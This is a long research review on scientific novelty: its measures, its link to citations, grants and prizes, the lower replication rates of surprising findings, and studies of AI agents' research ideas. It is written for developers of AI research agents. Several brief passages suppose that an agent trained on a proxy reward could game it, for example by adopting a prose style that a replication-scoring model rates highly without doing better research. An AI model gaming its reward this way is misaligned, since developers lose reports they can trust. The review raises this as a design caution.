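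Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used the content of papers instead of their references in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They built a network of chemicals from 6,455,756 biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals when a paper's index entry listed both. A *repeat* link joins two chemicals that an earlier paper had linked. A *new* link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a *jump* adds a chemical that was not yet in the network.

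There are many other measures of novelty, but Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, found no generally recognized method that works across disciplines, apart from peer review. They also point out that every measure compares a paper with a limited body of knowledge, so it can only show that the paper is new relative to that body.

### Do the measures agree with experts?

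Bornmann and colleagues compared the novelty scores of 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015 with the opinions of experts at F1000Prime, a service that recommends biomedical papers. The experts tag each paper they recommend, for example as a new finding or as a confirmation of earlier work. For the first measure, Bornmann and colleagues used a later version that divides the number of times two journals occur together by the number expected by chance. A pair expected ten times that occurs only twice has a commonness of 0.2. A paper's score is −ln of the tenth percentile of its pairs' commonness, so a tenth percentile of 0.2 gives a score of 1.6.

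The table shows how the expected number of tags changes when a score rises by one standard deviation. The third score is the share of a paper's keywords that are new to its subject area.

| Expert's tag | Unusual journal pairs | First-time journal pairs | New keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% | −6.6% |
| Interesting hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% | −1.3%* |
| New drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% | −12.2% |
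| New technique | +28.8% | −0.1%* | −7.8% |
| Confirmation | −13.5% | −0.7%* | −3.4% |
| Negative or null result | −19.9% | −4.8% | −9.1%* |

*Not statistically significant.

Unusual pairs pass this test, while first-time pairs and new keywords mostly fail it. Bornmann and colleagues therefore recommend the unusual-pairs measure and question the first-time-pairs one. Even so, a paper's unusual-pairs score barely improves a prediction of whether an expert will call the paper a new finding. The test covers only biomedicine, and the experts may have known how often other scientists had cited the papers.

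The three scores are also almost uncorrelated, with rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.1 in a larger sample that included papers the experts had not recommended. An agent that learned to raise one score would probably not raise the other two. If it learned to raise the one that experts agree with, it would probably also produce fewer confirmations and null results.

### Which novel papers attract citations

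Uzzi et al. call a paper a hit if it is in the top 5% by citations in its first eight years. They divided papers from 1990 to 2000 into four groups by whether each paper had an unusual tail and whether its median was in the more conventional half.

| Hits per 100 papers | Unusual tail | No unusual tail |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional median | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional median | 5.33 | 2.05 |

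Papers that combined a conventional core with an unusual tail became hits most often, at nearly twice the average rate. The two features seem to add up. An unusual tail goes with about 3.3 more hits per 100 papers whether or not the core is conventional, and a conventional core goes with about 3.8 more regardless of the tail. Papers that were unusual throughout did slightly worse than those with a conventional core and no unusual tail. Citations peaked for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. This pattern does not support telling an agent to make its ideas as unusual as possible.

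Papers that are new in more ways don't necessarily attract more citations either. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, studied 15,322 articles published in *Nature Communications* between 2016 and 2021. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to find the sentences in each introduction that describe the paper's contribution and sort them into new theory, new methods and new results. About 61% of the articles had only new results, and 37% had all three.

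The articles with only new results received about 19% more citations over five years than those with new theory, methods and results, after adjustment for team size, the authors' reputation and a few other factors. Their odds of being in the top 1% by citations were 1.43 times as high. Zhao and colleagues worry that citations undervalue work that is new in several ways. The gap could also arise because papers offering new theory and methods are more common in small specialities, where fewer people can cite them. The analysis adjusts only for four very broad areas, such as the life sciences, so it can't rule this out. The model that labelled the articles scored 0.77 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure (F1) when Zhao and colleagues checked it on 50 articles, and it can only classify the novelty that authors describe.

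Novel papers may also have to wait for their citations. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) summarise what Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found with their measure of first-time pairs. Novel papers receive more citations on average, but they are more likely to end up either highly cited or with few or no citations. They take longer to become highly cited, appear in less-cited journals, and get more of their citations from other fields. These results depend on the measure that did badly in the comparison with experts. However, Bornmann and colleagues mention a study of French scientists that used another score derived from references and also found that novelty brings more citations only in the long run.

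Zhao and Zhang's example of late recognition is Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity went unappreciated for 34 years. We remember such cases because the neglected paper turned out to be right, but most papers that go uncited for 34 years are not overlooked discoveries. Still, any reward that counts only two or three years of citations is likely to undervalue novel work that is recognized late, and an agent trained on early citations might learn to avoid such work.

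### When a risky project pays

A scientist choosing a project doesn't know whether it will lead to a paper. Foster and colleagues tried to work out whether novel projects are worth it, counting the ones that fail.

Foster and colleagues found that 85.8% of the links in papers from 1983 to 2008 were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the ratio of untried to known links grew from 22 to 188. They conclude that scientists increasingly prefer established topics. But many untried links are probably not worth trying, since most pairs of chemicals have no interesting connection.

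A repeat link means only that two chemicals occur together in another paper, which may ask a completely different question about them. So the 85.8% is evidence that scientists stay close to familiar topics, but not that they spend much time replicating each other's results.

To compare whole projects, Foster and colleagues call a paper a jump if it contains at least one new chemical, new if it contains at least one new link but no new chemical, and a repeat otherwise. In the three years after publication, repeat papers received 8.38 citations on average, new papers 11.00 and jumps 12.90. A project's expected citations are its chance of producing a paper multiplied by the average for that type of paper. A new project therefore does as well as a repeat when

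*p*(new) × 11.00 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38

which gives *p*(new) = 0.76 × *p*(repeat). The same calculation for a jump gives 8.38/12.90, or 0.65. If 90% of repeat projects succeed, for example, a new project needs a 69% chance of success and a jump needs 58%. Suppose the new project's chance is really 50%. It will then earn 5.5 citations on average, against 7.5 for the repeat.

Foster and colleagues think new projects and jumps are unlikely to succeed that often, and conclude that repeats are probably the best strategy for a scientist who only wants citations. But this is their judgement, because failed projects leave no papers and nobody has measured the actual success rates. The calculation also counts citations for only three years, which may be too short. If new papers eventually earned twice as many citations as repeats, a new project would need only half a repeat's chance of success to do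 as well.

The calculation assumes that a failed project uses as much of its budget as a successful one. That is often roughly true for a laboratory that has hired people and bought equipment, but an AI research agent may be able to abandon a failing project early. If every failure becomes obvious after a fifth of the budget and the agent uses the rest for other projects, it should compare citations per unit of computing time. A repeat project with a 90% chance of success uses 92% of its budget on average, so it yields 7.54/0.92 = 8.2 citations per full budget. The other two types can match that with much lower chances of success.

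| Type of project | Mean citations | Chance of success needed, if failures cost the full budget | Chance needed, if failures cost a fifth of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 90% | 90% |
| New | 11.00 | 69% | 37% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 58% | 26% |

Agents may therefore have a better reason than people to try long shots, as long as they can recognise failure early. But some good ideas will look bad at first, and agents will drop them.

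Because publication records leave out failures, they can even make novelty look valuable when it isn't. Imagine 100 repeat projects and 100 new ones, where half of each group would get 13 citations if published and the other half would get 4. Journals accept all the repeats, which average 8.5 citations. They also accept the 50 better new projects, but only 10 of the weaker ones, because an unfamiliar idea has to be more impressive to get in. The published new papers then average 11.5 citations. Someone comparing only the published papers would conclude that novelty adds three citations, when it adds none. A scientist who switched from repeats to new projects would get about a fifth fewer citations, because 100 new projects produce 690 citations and 100 repeats produce 850.

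Real journals may not work this way, but the invented averages are close to the real ones, and Foster and colleagues do think that incremental results are relatively easy to publish. Unlike a simple comparison of average citations, their break-even calculation accounts for rejected projects, since rejection lowers the chance of success.

### Gambling on a prize

Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists choose risky projects, even if these earn too few citations to be worthwhile, because they are gambling on exceptional recognition. They examined 241,176 articles by winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry, and found more jumps and more new links within established clusters of chemicals than in other scientists' work. The differences were small in absolute terms but substantial given how rare such links are. They admit that they can't tell whether the winners took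 more risks, had better foresight or were luckier.

In *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison. They matched each of 4,470 prizewinners with about four scientists in the same field who had started publishing at about the same time and had very similar numbers of papers and citations in each year before the prize. They then compared how novel the two groups' papers were, as measured by unusual combinations of references, how well the papers combined old and recent work, and how many disciplines they drew together.

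The two groups were similar on all three measures until four or five years before the prize. The winners then pulled ahead. The gap was widest in the year of the prize and stayed about that wide for the rest of their careers. Because the groups had equal citations before the prize, higher citation counts alone can't explain the winners' greater novelty. The difference in novelty is small, however. In a model that also accounts for the scientists' collaborations, the winners' share of novel papers is higher by about half a percentage point before the prize (0.005) and two percentage points afterwards (0.018).

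This study is weak evidence that a scientist starting a novel project is likely to succeed. Tian and colleagues matched on citations, so they compared prizewinners only with other successful people. The comparison leaves out anyone who spent ten years on unusual ideas that came to nothing, because they would have too few citations to match a winner. Tian and colleagues do not claim that novelty causes prizes. Prize committees may look for novelty, or a scientist who has just opened up a new subject may both win a prize and find it easy to keep producing unusual papers.

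### Grants that reward novelty and penalise risk

Grants are better evidence of attitudes to risk, because funders decide before they know what a project will produce. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods that began between 1980 and 2015 under the NIH's standard research grant. Scientists can apply to renew a grant at the end of each period, and about 45% of the grants in the study were renewed.

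Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways, using papers from the grant period that was ending. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for factors including the scientist's age, record and institution.

| Measure of risk | A grant scores high if | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most and least cited papers are far apart | 9.5 percentage points lower |
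| Disruption | later papers cite its work without citing what that work built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | it combines topics that are new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | it combines topics that similar grants don't | 4.0 points lower |

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's novelty by counting how many of its pairs of topics had first appeared together in any biomedical paper within the previous three years. Grants with more of these new pairs had higher renewal rates, and the advantage was about as large as the penalties for risk. Those penalties remained after adjustment for novelty.

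In these results, the NIH appears to favour novelty and penalise risk. The complaints that science is too timid and that it overvalues novelty can therefore both be true of the same agency, because novel work is not always risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the ulcer research as an example of novel work that was not especially risky. The idea was fairly simple to test, and Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself to show that they caused gastritis.

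The test is only partial, because grant renewals don't show how science treats replication, and a funder that rewards novelty may or may not neglect checking. But the records make it more plausible that scientists respond to their incentives by choosing safe projects that look new. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders may favour "safe" forms of novelty.

Studies of other funders have mostly found a penalty for novelty. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Stephan and Wang (2022) studied the European Research Council, which the EU set up to support "high risk/high gain" work. Applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to get a grant, even if they also had papers in the top 1% by citations. Franzoni and Veugelers describe similar results from Switzerland, and an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which reviewers gave lower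 scores to highly novel proposals. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. After panels discussed them, though, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to get funding than others with the same average score, compared with a usual funding rate of about 21%.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. Veugelers and colleagues use first-time pairs of journals, the score that did badly against expert opinion, as a stand-in for risk. Timing may matter more. Proposed novel work might fail, but by the time a scientist asks the NIH to renew a grant, the novel work is already in print. Reviewers may well distrust novel work until it has succeeded and then favor it. That would explain both sets of results, although nobody has tested it directly.

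Is the NIH's penalty for risk too large? Some penalty could be sensible, since many risky projects are simply bad. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that it is probably excessive, for two reasons:

- **The penalty is sometimes larger for novel work.** Reviewers know less about how valuable novel work will be, so they have more to learn from letting it continue. But the penalty was clearly larger on only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out.
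- **Risky grants that did win renewal led to more citations in patents.** If reviewers held every grant to the same standard, the risky ones that got through should do no better than the rest. This held for all four measures, but the result for extreme outcomes reversed after adjustment for the scientist's earlier output.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the measures partly capture success. A grant scores high on extreme outcomes only if at least one of its papers did very well, and such a grant might lead to more patents whether or not it was risky. All four measures also describe work the scientist has just finished. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see the renewal proposals, so they had to assume that the next project would be about as risky.

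### Would more novelty earn more?

All these records describe people who chose their own projects. If good ideas both lead scientists to look in unusual places and attract citations, papers with unusual references would be cited more even if adding such references to an ordinary project achieved nothing. Team size may produce a similar pattern. Uzzi et al. found an unusual tail in 49.7% of papers by three or more authors but only 36.1% of solo papers, and larger teams also received more citations for almost any mix of conventional and unusual references. Researchers can adjust for the number of authors, but not for the quality of the idea, which the databases don't record.

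Comparing funders has the same problem. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study in which scientists with long-term support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, produced more novel work than similar NIH-funded scientists, with more hits and more flops. The institute's grants last longer and don't require preliminary results, and that freedom may have made the scientists bolder, but the institute may also have picked people who were already bold.

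Veugelers and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by following applicants before and after the European grant decisions. For established scientists, winning a grant made no clear difference to the novelty of their work. Early-career winners went on to do more novel work than applicants who had narrowly missed out, but partly because the unsuccessful applicants did less of it than before. The researchers cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that risky work isn't rewarded. This is some evidence that rewards change what scientists choose to study, but not that the change leads to better science.

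Unusual combinations may attract attention partly because they are rare, so even a real benefit from novelty might shrink if a thousand agents looked for them and made them common. Citations also measure attention, and can't by themselves show whether a finding would replicate. A developer can get better evidence than these databases provide by randomly giving some copies of an agent a reward for novelty and others a different reward, then checking all their results, including the failures.

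## Replication studies: are surprising findings less reliable?

Since 2011, large groups of researchers have repeated hundreds of published studies to find out how often the results replicate. If surprising findings replicate less often than ordinary ones, an AI research agent that looks for surprises should expect more of its results to be wrong.

### How often published results replicate

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications from SCORE, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The researchers randomly chose 1,500 papers from a set of 3,900 published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, then looked for teams that could repeat the studies. The teams completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals.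 Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. The median sample size was 545, compared with 206 in the original studies.

A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated. About 40% of the replications found no significant effect, and nearly 10% found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

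This doesn't mean that half of the original claims were false, because some of the failed replications probably tested real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported. A sample of 545 would almost always detect a correlation of 0.25, but it would detect one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. The success rate also ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen definitions of success that Tyner and colleagues tried. A successful replication doesn't prove a claim either, because it may share a design flaw with the original.

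SCORE provides a base rate for replication but does not test whether novelty makes findings less reliable. Tyner and colleagues chose papers by journal and year, not by how surprising they were, and did not examine what distinguished the findings that replicated from those that did not. If half of the papers were surprising, the 49% average could mean that surprising findings replicate 35% of the time and ordinary ones 63%, or that both kinds replicate at the same rate. Tyner and colleagues add that nobody knows the best replication rate for science, since researchers who take risks on unlikely ideas should expect many false leads.

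### Ratings of surprise

An earlier project did record how surprising each finding was. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. To limit cherry-picking, teams chose from a small batch of articles at a time and usually repeated the last experiment in the article they chose. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications.

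The table shows how features of the original studies correlated with successful replication.

| Feature of the original study | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Higher *p*-value (weaker evidence) | −0.33 |
| Larger effect | 0.30 |
| More surprising result | −0.24 |
| More important result | −0.11 |
| More experienced team | −0.07 |

Surprising results replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24 between surprise and replication. If surprise made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would occur in only about 2% of samples this size. But the project examined many correlations in an exploratory analysis, so one or two could easily look this strong by chance. Surprise was only weakly related to how much the effects shrank, with a correlation of 0.10.

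Dougherty and Horne (2022) reanalysed these ratings in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, adjusting for citations and the prestige of the first author's institution. Each one-unit rise in surprise roughly halved the odds of replication, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 34%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from an 11% to a 71% reduction in the odds. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured the hypothesis that surprise makes no difference, but by too little to settle the question.

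Differences between subfields, which neither analysis adjusts for, may explain part of the correlation. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, 14 of 55 social psychology results replicated (25%), compared with 21 of 42 in cognitive psychology (50%). If the raters found social psychology more surprising, surprise would appear to predict failure to replicate even if it made no difference within either subfield.

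Evidence from laypeople is similar. In a 2019 study led by Suzanne Hoogeveen, described in the magazine *The Psychologist*, they predicted fairly well which of 27 high-profile social science findings would replicate. They seemed to rely on how likely each finding sounded. The researchers concluded that intuitive effects are more replicable than very surprising ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. The study is a useful check on the expert ratings, but 27 famous findings are a small and unusual sample.

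A result can also be new without being surprising, because nobody has reported it before. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compares 156 studies that newspapers covered with later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The meta-analyses confirmed 18 of the 53 first reports of an association (34%) and 58 of the 103 follow-up studies (56%). The gap may partly reflect which studies journalists chose to cover, since a first report probably needs a dramatic result to get into a newspaper. First reports may also come from smaller studies.

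### Citations and media coverage

Most papers have no surprise rating, so researchers often use attention as a substitute. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) studied 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology journals, economics journals, and social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that this is because those papers had more interesting findings.

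Papers that failed to replicate received, on average, 153 more citations each than papers that replicated. The paper describes replicable papers as "cited 153 times less, on average", and a press release from UC San Diego, *A New Replication Crisis*, used similar wording. The magazine Horizons misread this difference as a ratio and reported that non-replicable papers were cited "over 150 times more often". The yearly figures confirm that it is a difference. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year, and the data cover about nine years per paper, for a total gap of roughly 140.

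Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found the largest gap among papers in *Nature* and *Science*. In the psychology project alone, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The differences between the three projects were not significant either, so the data can't show that the gap is specific to certain journals, but the evidence that it exists in psychology is weak.

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) examined far more papers in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*. They trained a machine learning model on the text of studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, then used it to estimate how likely other papers were to replicate. According to Times Higher Education, the model scored more than 14,000 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published in 20 years. Papers with more media coverage had lower scores, but citation counts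 were unrelated to scores. Wu and colleagues think the media prefer surprising and counterintuitive results.

There are at least two possible reasons why the studies disagree about citations:

- **They cover different fields.** Wu and colleagues studied only psychology, where Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found little difference.
- **They measure replicability differently.** Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the results of actual replications, while Wu and colleagues used a model's predictions. Errors in those predictions could hide a real relationship.

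The difference in fields seems more important. Dougherty and Horne also found no relationship between replication and citations, and a model's errors can't explain that result because they used 190 actual replications, mostly in psychology. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used some of the same replications, though, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The link with media coverage needs more caution, because it depends on the model. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) found 37 duplicates among the 388 entries used for training, and three papers labelled as both a success and a failure. Their version of the model was right 63% of the time, compared with the reported 68%, and reached 70% after they cleaned the data and adjusted the model. In a similar collection of 299 replications, 42% succeeded, so always predicting failure would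 be right 58% of the time.

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also found that the scores correlated with features of the writing, such as the number of nouns. This suggests another explanation for the link with media coverage. Journalists may prefer papers written in a lively style, and the model may give that style low scores, whether or not the findings are surprising.

Writing style may still be a clue to whether a study will replicate. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues assembled the collection of 299 replications for *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*. They found that a study's text slightly improved predictions even after they adjusted for its topic, design and statistics. Studies that failed to replicate tended to use vaguer, more positive and more persuasive language. A model that learns from style can therefore predict replication without evaluating whether a claim is plausible.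 Using its scores to reward an AI research agent would be risky, because the agent could learn to write in a style that scores well without doing better research.

Papers often continue to be cited as if nothing had changed after they fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure, and that the citation gap between nonreplicable and replicable papers didn't shrink. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found somewhat more correction in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They estimated that failing to replicate reduced citations to 228 psychology papers by an average of 14%, with the reduction growing over time. Their larger sample may have revealed a decline that the smaller study missed. Even so, an agent that knew these findings only through papers citing them would usually not learn that they had failed to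 replicate.

### Three possible explanations

If surprising findings do replicate less often, the cause could be low prior probability, low statistical power or laxer review, and each calls for a different remedy.

The simplest explanation is that surprising hypotheses have a low prior probability, and positive results are more often false when the hypothesis is unlikely. Scientific American's *Why Bad Science Is Sometimes More Appealing Than Good Science* makes a version of this argument about surprising results, which conflict with past experience.

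The best evidence that surprising findings are less reliable comes from prediction markets. Before a study is repeated, experts bet on whether it will replicate, and the price reflects how likely they think that is. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, papers with lower prices were less likely to replicate and had more citations. Both relationships remained after adjustment for the original study's power. This suggests that experts noticed something besides small samples. One obvious possibility is that they found the claims implausible, but they might also have noticed a weak design or a suspicious analysis.

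Low power could produce the same pattern, because a small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large. With 50 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, any significant result in the right direction will be at least roughly 2.8 times the true value. That exaggeration alone may make the result seem surprising, and a replication of the same size would probably fail even though the effect is real.

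Statistical power clearly matters to some extent. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that replicated had higher power, and in the Open Science Collaboration's data, the strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than surprise did. But nobody has shown that surprising studies have lower power than ordinary ones, and the prediction markets suggest that power isn't the whole explanation.

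The third possibility is that reviewers accept weaker evidence for interesting results. This could make surprising findings less reliable even if surprising hypotheses were just as likely as ordinary ones to be true before testing. Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising hypotheses and 1,000 ordinary ones, and 300 in each group are true. Every test has a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If journals publish a surprising claim after one positive test, they will publish 240 true claims and 35 false ones, so 87% will be true. If they require a second, independent positive test for ordinary claims, they will publish 192 true ones and about two false ones, so 99% will be true.

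Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept papers that experts can predict will fail to replicate because reviewers trade reliability for interest. They acknowledge that they can't test this, partly because they have no data on rejected papers. Reviewers may also simply miss what a prediction market detects, since a journal usually relies on a few reviewers, while a market combines the views of many traders who have money at stake.

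Dougherty and Horne found some indirect evidence for laxer review. Journals with higher impact factors, meaning that other papers cite their articles more often, published slightly more surprising results, and the statistical evidence in their papers was weaker. Good reviewing would produce the opposite pattern, because an unlikely claim should need more evidence than a likely one. But the relationships were very weak, and the analysis doesn't show that the same papers were both surprising and poorly supported.

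Low prior probability is the best supported of the three as a reason why surprise itself should predict failure. Laxer review is plausible but largely untested. They could all be true at once, and a developer of AI research agents should consider each of them:

- **If surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true,** the agent should retest positive results before building on them.
- **If the problem is low power,** it should run larger experiments.
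- **If the problem is laxer review,** the developer should make sure that the system grading the agent's papers doesn't accept weaker evidence for more exciting claims.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest *registered reports* as a remedy for laxer review. A journal's reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, so a striking result can't sway them. A developer could do the same by grading an agent's experimental plan before the agent runs it.

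### Can careful methods make new findings reliable?

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) appeared to show that new findings can be highly replicable if researchers use good methods. Brian Nosek, who co-wrote *Scientific Utopia*, was also an author. Four laboratories looked for new effects in pilot studies, and each chose four to test further. The laboratory that had found an effect tested it again on about 1,500 people or more, and then all four laboratories tried to replicate it with samples of similar size. The paper reported that 55 of the 64 replications succeeded (86%), and credited practices such as large samples and *preregistration*, which means recording a study's hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

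The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted the paper in 2024, after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer led to an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice. It lists four main concerns:

- The paper was not transparent about the hypotheses the project was designed to test, and misstated them.
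- The authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although the paper said they had.
- They had chosen outcome measures and analyses after seeing the data.
- They had not reported all of their data and analyses.

Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, also found that it was inconsistent about what counted as an original discovery, which was sometimes an effect from a pilot study and sometimes one from the larger test that followed. According to the paper, the laboratories had preregistered all their pilots, but Jessica could find only a handful of the preregistrations.

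The replication rate depends on which effects are counted. Of the 16 effects that the laboratories put forward, 13 (81%) were significant in the first large test. If the laboratories had first found 40 promising effects and dropped 24 that disappeared in informal checks, only 13 of the 40, or about a third, would have held up. The paper says that the laboratories did not put every pilot forward, but without more detail about the pilots, we can't know how much this selection affected the rate.

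Even if all its numbers were correct, the study could not show that good methods caused the high replication rate, because all four laboratories used the same practices and there was no comparison group. The high rate could be due to the choice of effects or to the simplicity of the experiments, each of which compared two conditions online.

The concerns quoted from the notice do not include false data, so some weaker evidence remains. The 16 effects were about as large in the replications as in the first large tests, whereas the median correlation in SCORE fell by more than half. One likely reason is that SCORE started from published positive results, which tend to be exaggerated because journals favour significant findings. The four laboratories had committed to reporting their first large tests whatever the result. So new effects need not shrink when researchers repeat them, as long as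 the first estimate comes from a large test that they would have reported either way. But this evidence comes from 16 simple experiments that the laboratories chose themselves, and it does not show that surprising findings are as reliable as ordinary ones.

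## How varied and how new AI-generated ideas are

Looking for surprising results probably makes research less reliable, so an agent told to be novel should at least produce something new. Several studies from 2026 compare large collections of AI-generated ideas with human papers, and others examine the programs agents write when they work on a problem for hours. Variety has to be measured separately, because experts who rate ideas one at a time can't see whether an agent keeps proposing the same kind of idea.

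### Ideas from agents told to be novel

Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They gave an agent the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for one research idea. They ran each of five language models in five set-ups: the idea stage of the AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory, the rebuilt Co-Scientist, and a plain prompt. In all but the plain prompt, the agent could also search for other papers from before the cut-off date. Every set-up included a request for novelty, which in the plain prompt was worded as "ONE novel research idea".

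To compare ideas with papers, Tang and Yang had a language model reduce each of them to a research question and a method. An embedding model then turned each text into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), giving similar lists to texts on similar subjects. The *cosine distance* between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Tang and Yang used four measures:

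- **Breadth** is the average distance between pairs of ideas from the same research area.
- **Distance from the starting papers** is how far an idea is from the average of its five papers. The human comparison is later papers that cite at least one of the five.
- **Coverage of next year's topics** is the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year (the top 10%) that appear anywhere in the ideas.
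- **The citation score** is the average score of the 20 human papers closest to an idea. A paper's score is log(1 + citations), minus the average for other papers from the same area and year.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's topics | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

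The AI ideas scored lower on all four measures. Their breadth was lower in 11 of the 12 fields, the exception being mathematics. Telling agents to be novel did not make their ideas as varied as human papers. But every set-up included that instruction, so the study can't show whether it helped, did harm or made no difference.

In one example, the model Gemma 4 received five papers about learning from networks. One used random walks through a network, and another, Polynormer, used polynomials. The five set-ups produced ideas named PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. Any of these might be worth testing, but most mainly recombine parts of the five papers.

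Tang and Yang also had language models check whether each idea's question or method already appeared in its five papers. About 90% of the ideas had a new method, but only 10.5% asked a new question. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. Tang and Yang give no comparable figures for human papers, many of which also apply new methods to old questions, so it is hard to tell how unusual the low share of new questions is.

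Agent Laboratory, the framework with the instruction to be "unlike anything seen before", produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers (0.382) but also the least varied (0.541). One possible reason is that its agents are also prompted to say which machine learning models to use. In a field like sociology, that would move ideas away from the starting papers and closer to one another.

Mixing models or frameworks makes the ideas somewhat more varied. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, and ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart, so either kind of mixing closes a little over a third of the gap in breadth. A developer who runs many agents at once, for example on alignment research, has a reason to build them on more than one model.

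### Which findings hold up

The citation result is the weakest. The score is a logarithm, so a gap of 0.105 means about 10% fewer citations, although Tang and Yang describe the AI score as 21.3% lower. The averages for the five frameworks, from 0.411 to 0.427, are all higher than the overall figure of 0.387 and would put the gap at 6 to 8%. The citations of a paper's neighbours barely predict its own (a correlation of 0.155), and even a perfect forecast of citations would measure only attention. In their results, Tang and Yang compare the citations of the AI ideas' neighbours with the human papers' own citations. This is unfair to the AI ideas, because a well-cited paper usually has less-cited neighbours.

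Coverage of next year's topics is also a poor measure of exploration. It rewards agents for anticipating what will be popular, so an agent that found a promising but neglected question would get no credit. A more varied collection of ideas also tends to cover more keywords, so this measure partly repeats the result for breadth.

The agents stayed close to their starting papers, but several of their prompts included instructions to do so. ResearchAgent, for example, was instructed to keep the main paper "the focal point" of its search for a problem. Human authors had no such restriction, and a later paper counts as follow-on work even if it cites only one of the five starting papers, perhaps just for a statistical method. The finding describes how people currently set up these agents, and is weak evidence of how far the agents' ideas could move from the starting papers under other instructions.

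The lower breadth does not depend on follow-on papers, because Tang and Yang compared the ideas with the starting papers. It doesn't seem to be a weakness of small models either. Four of the five models were fairly small open ones, and GPT-5.4 produced only about 1% of the ideas. But GPT-5.4's ideas were the least varied of all (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers) and stayed closest to the starting papers. For GPT-5.4, only the gap in citation score disappeared.

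A more serious problem is that the study compares proposals with published papers. Human authors have different data, equipment and training, and their projects change as results come in. An idea based on five abstracts has none of these sources of variety. A fairer comparison would use human researchers' proposals based on the same abstracts, which might well resemble each other more than finished papers do. Still, a developer who wants agents to take over choosing research questions needs them to match the variety of real science, wherever it comes from.

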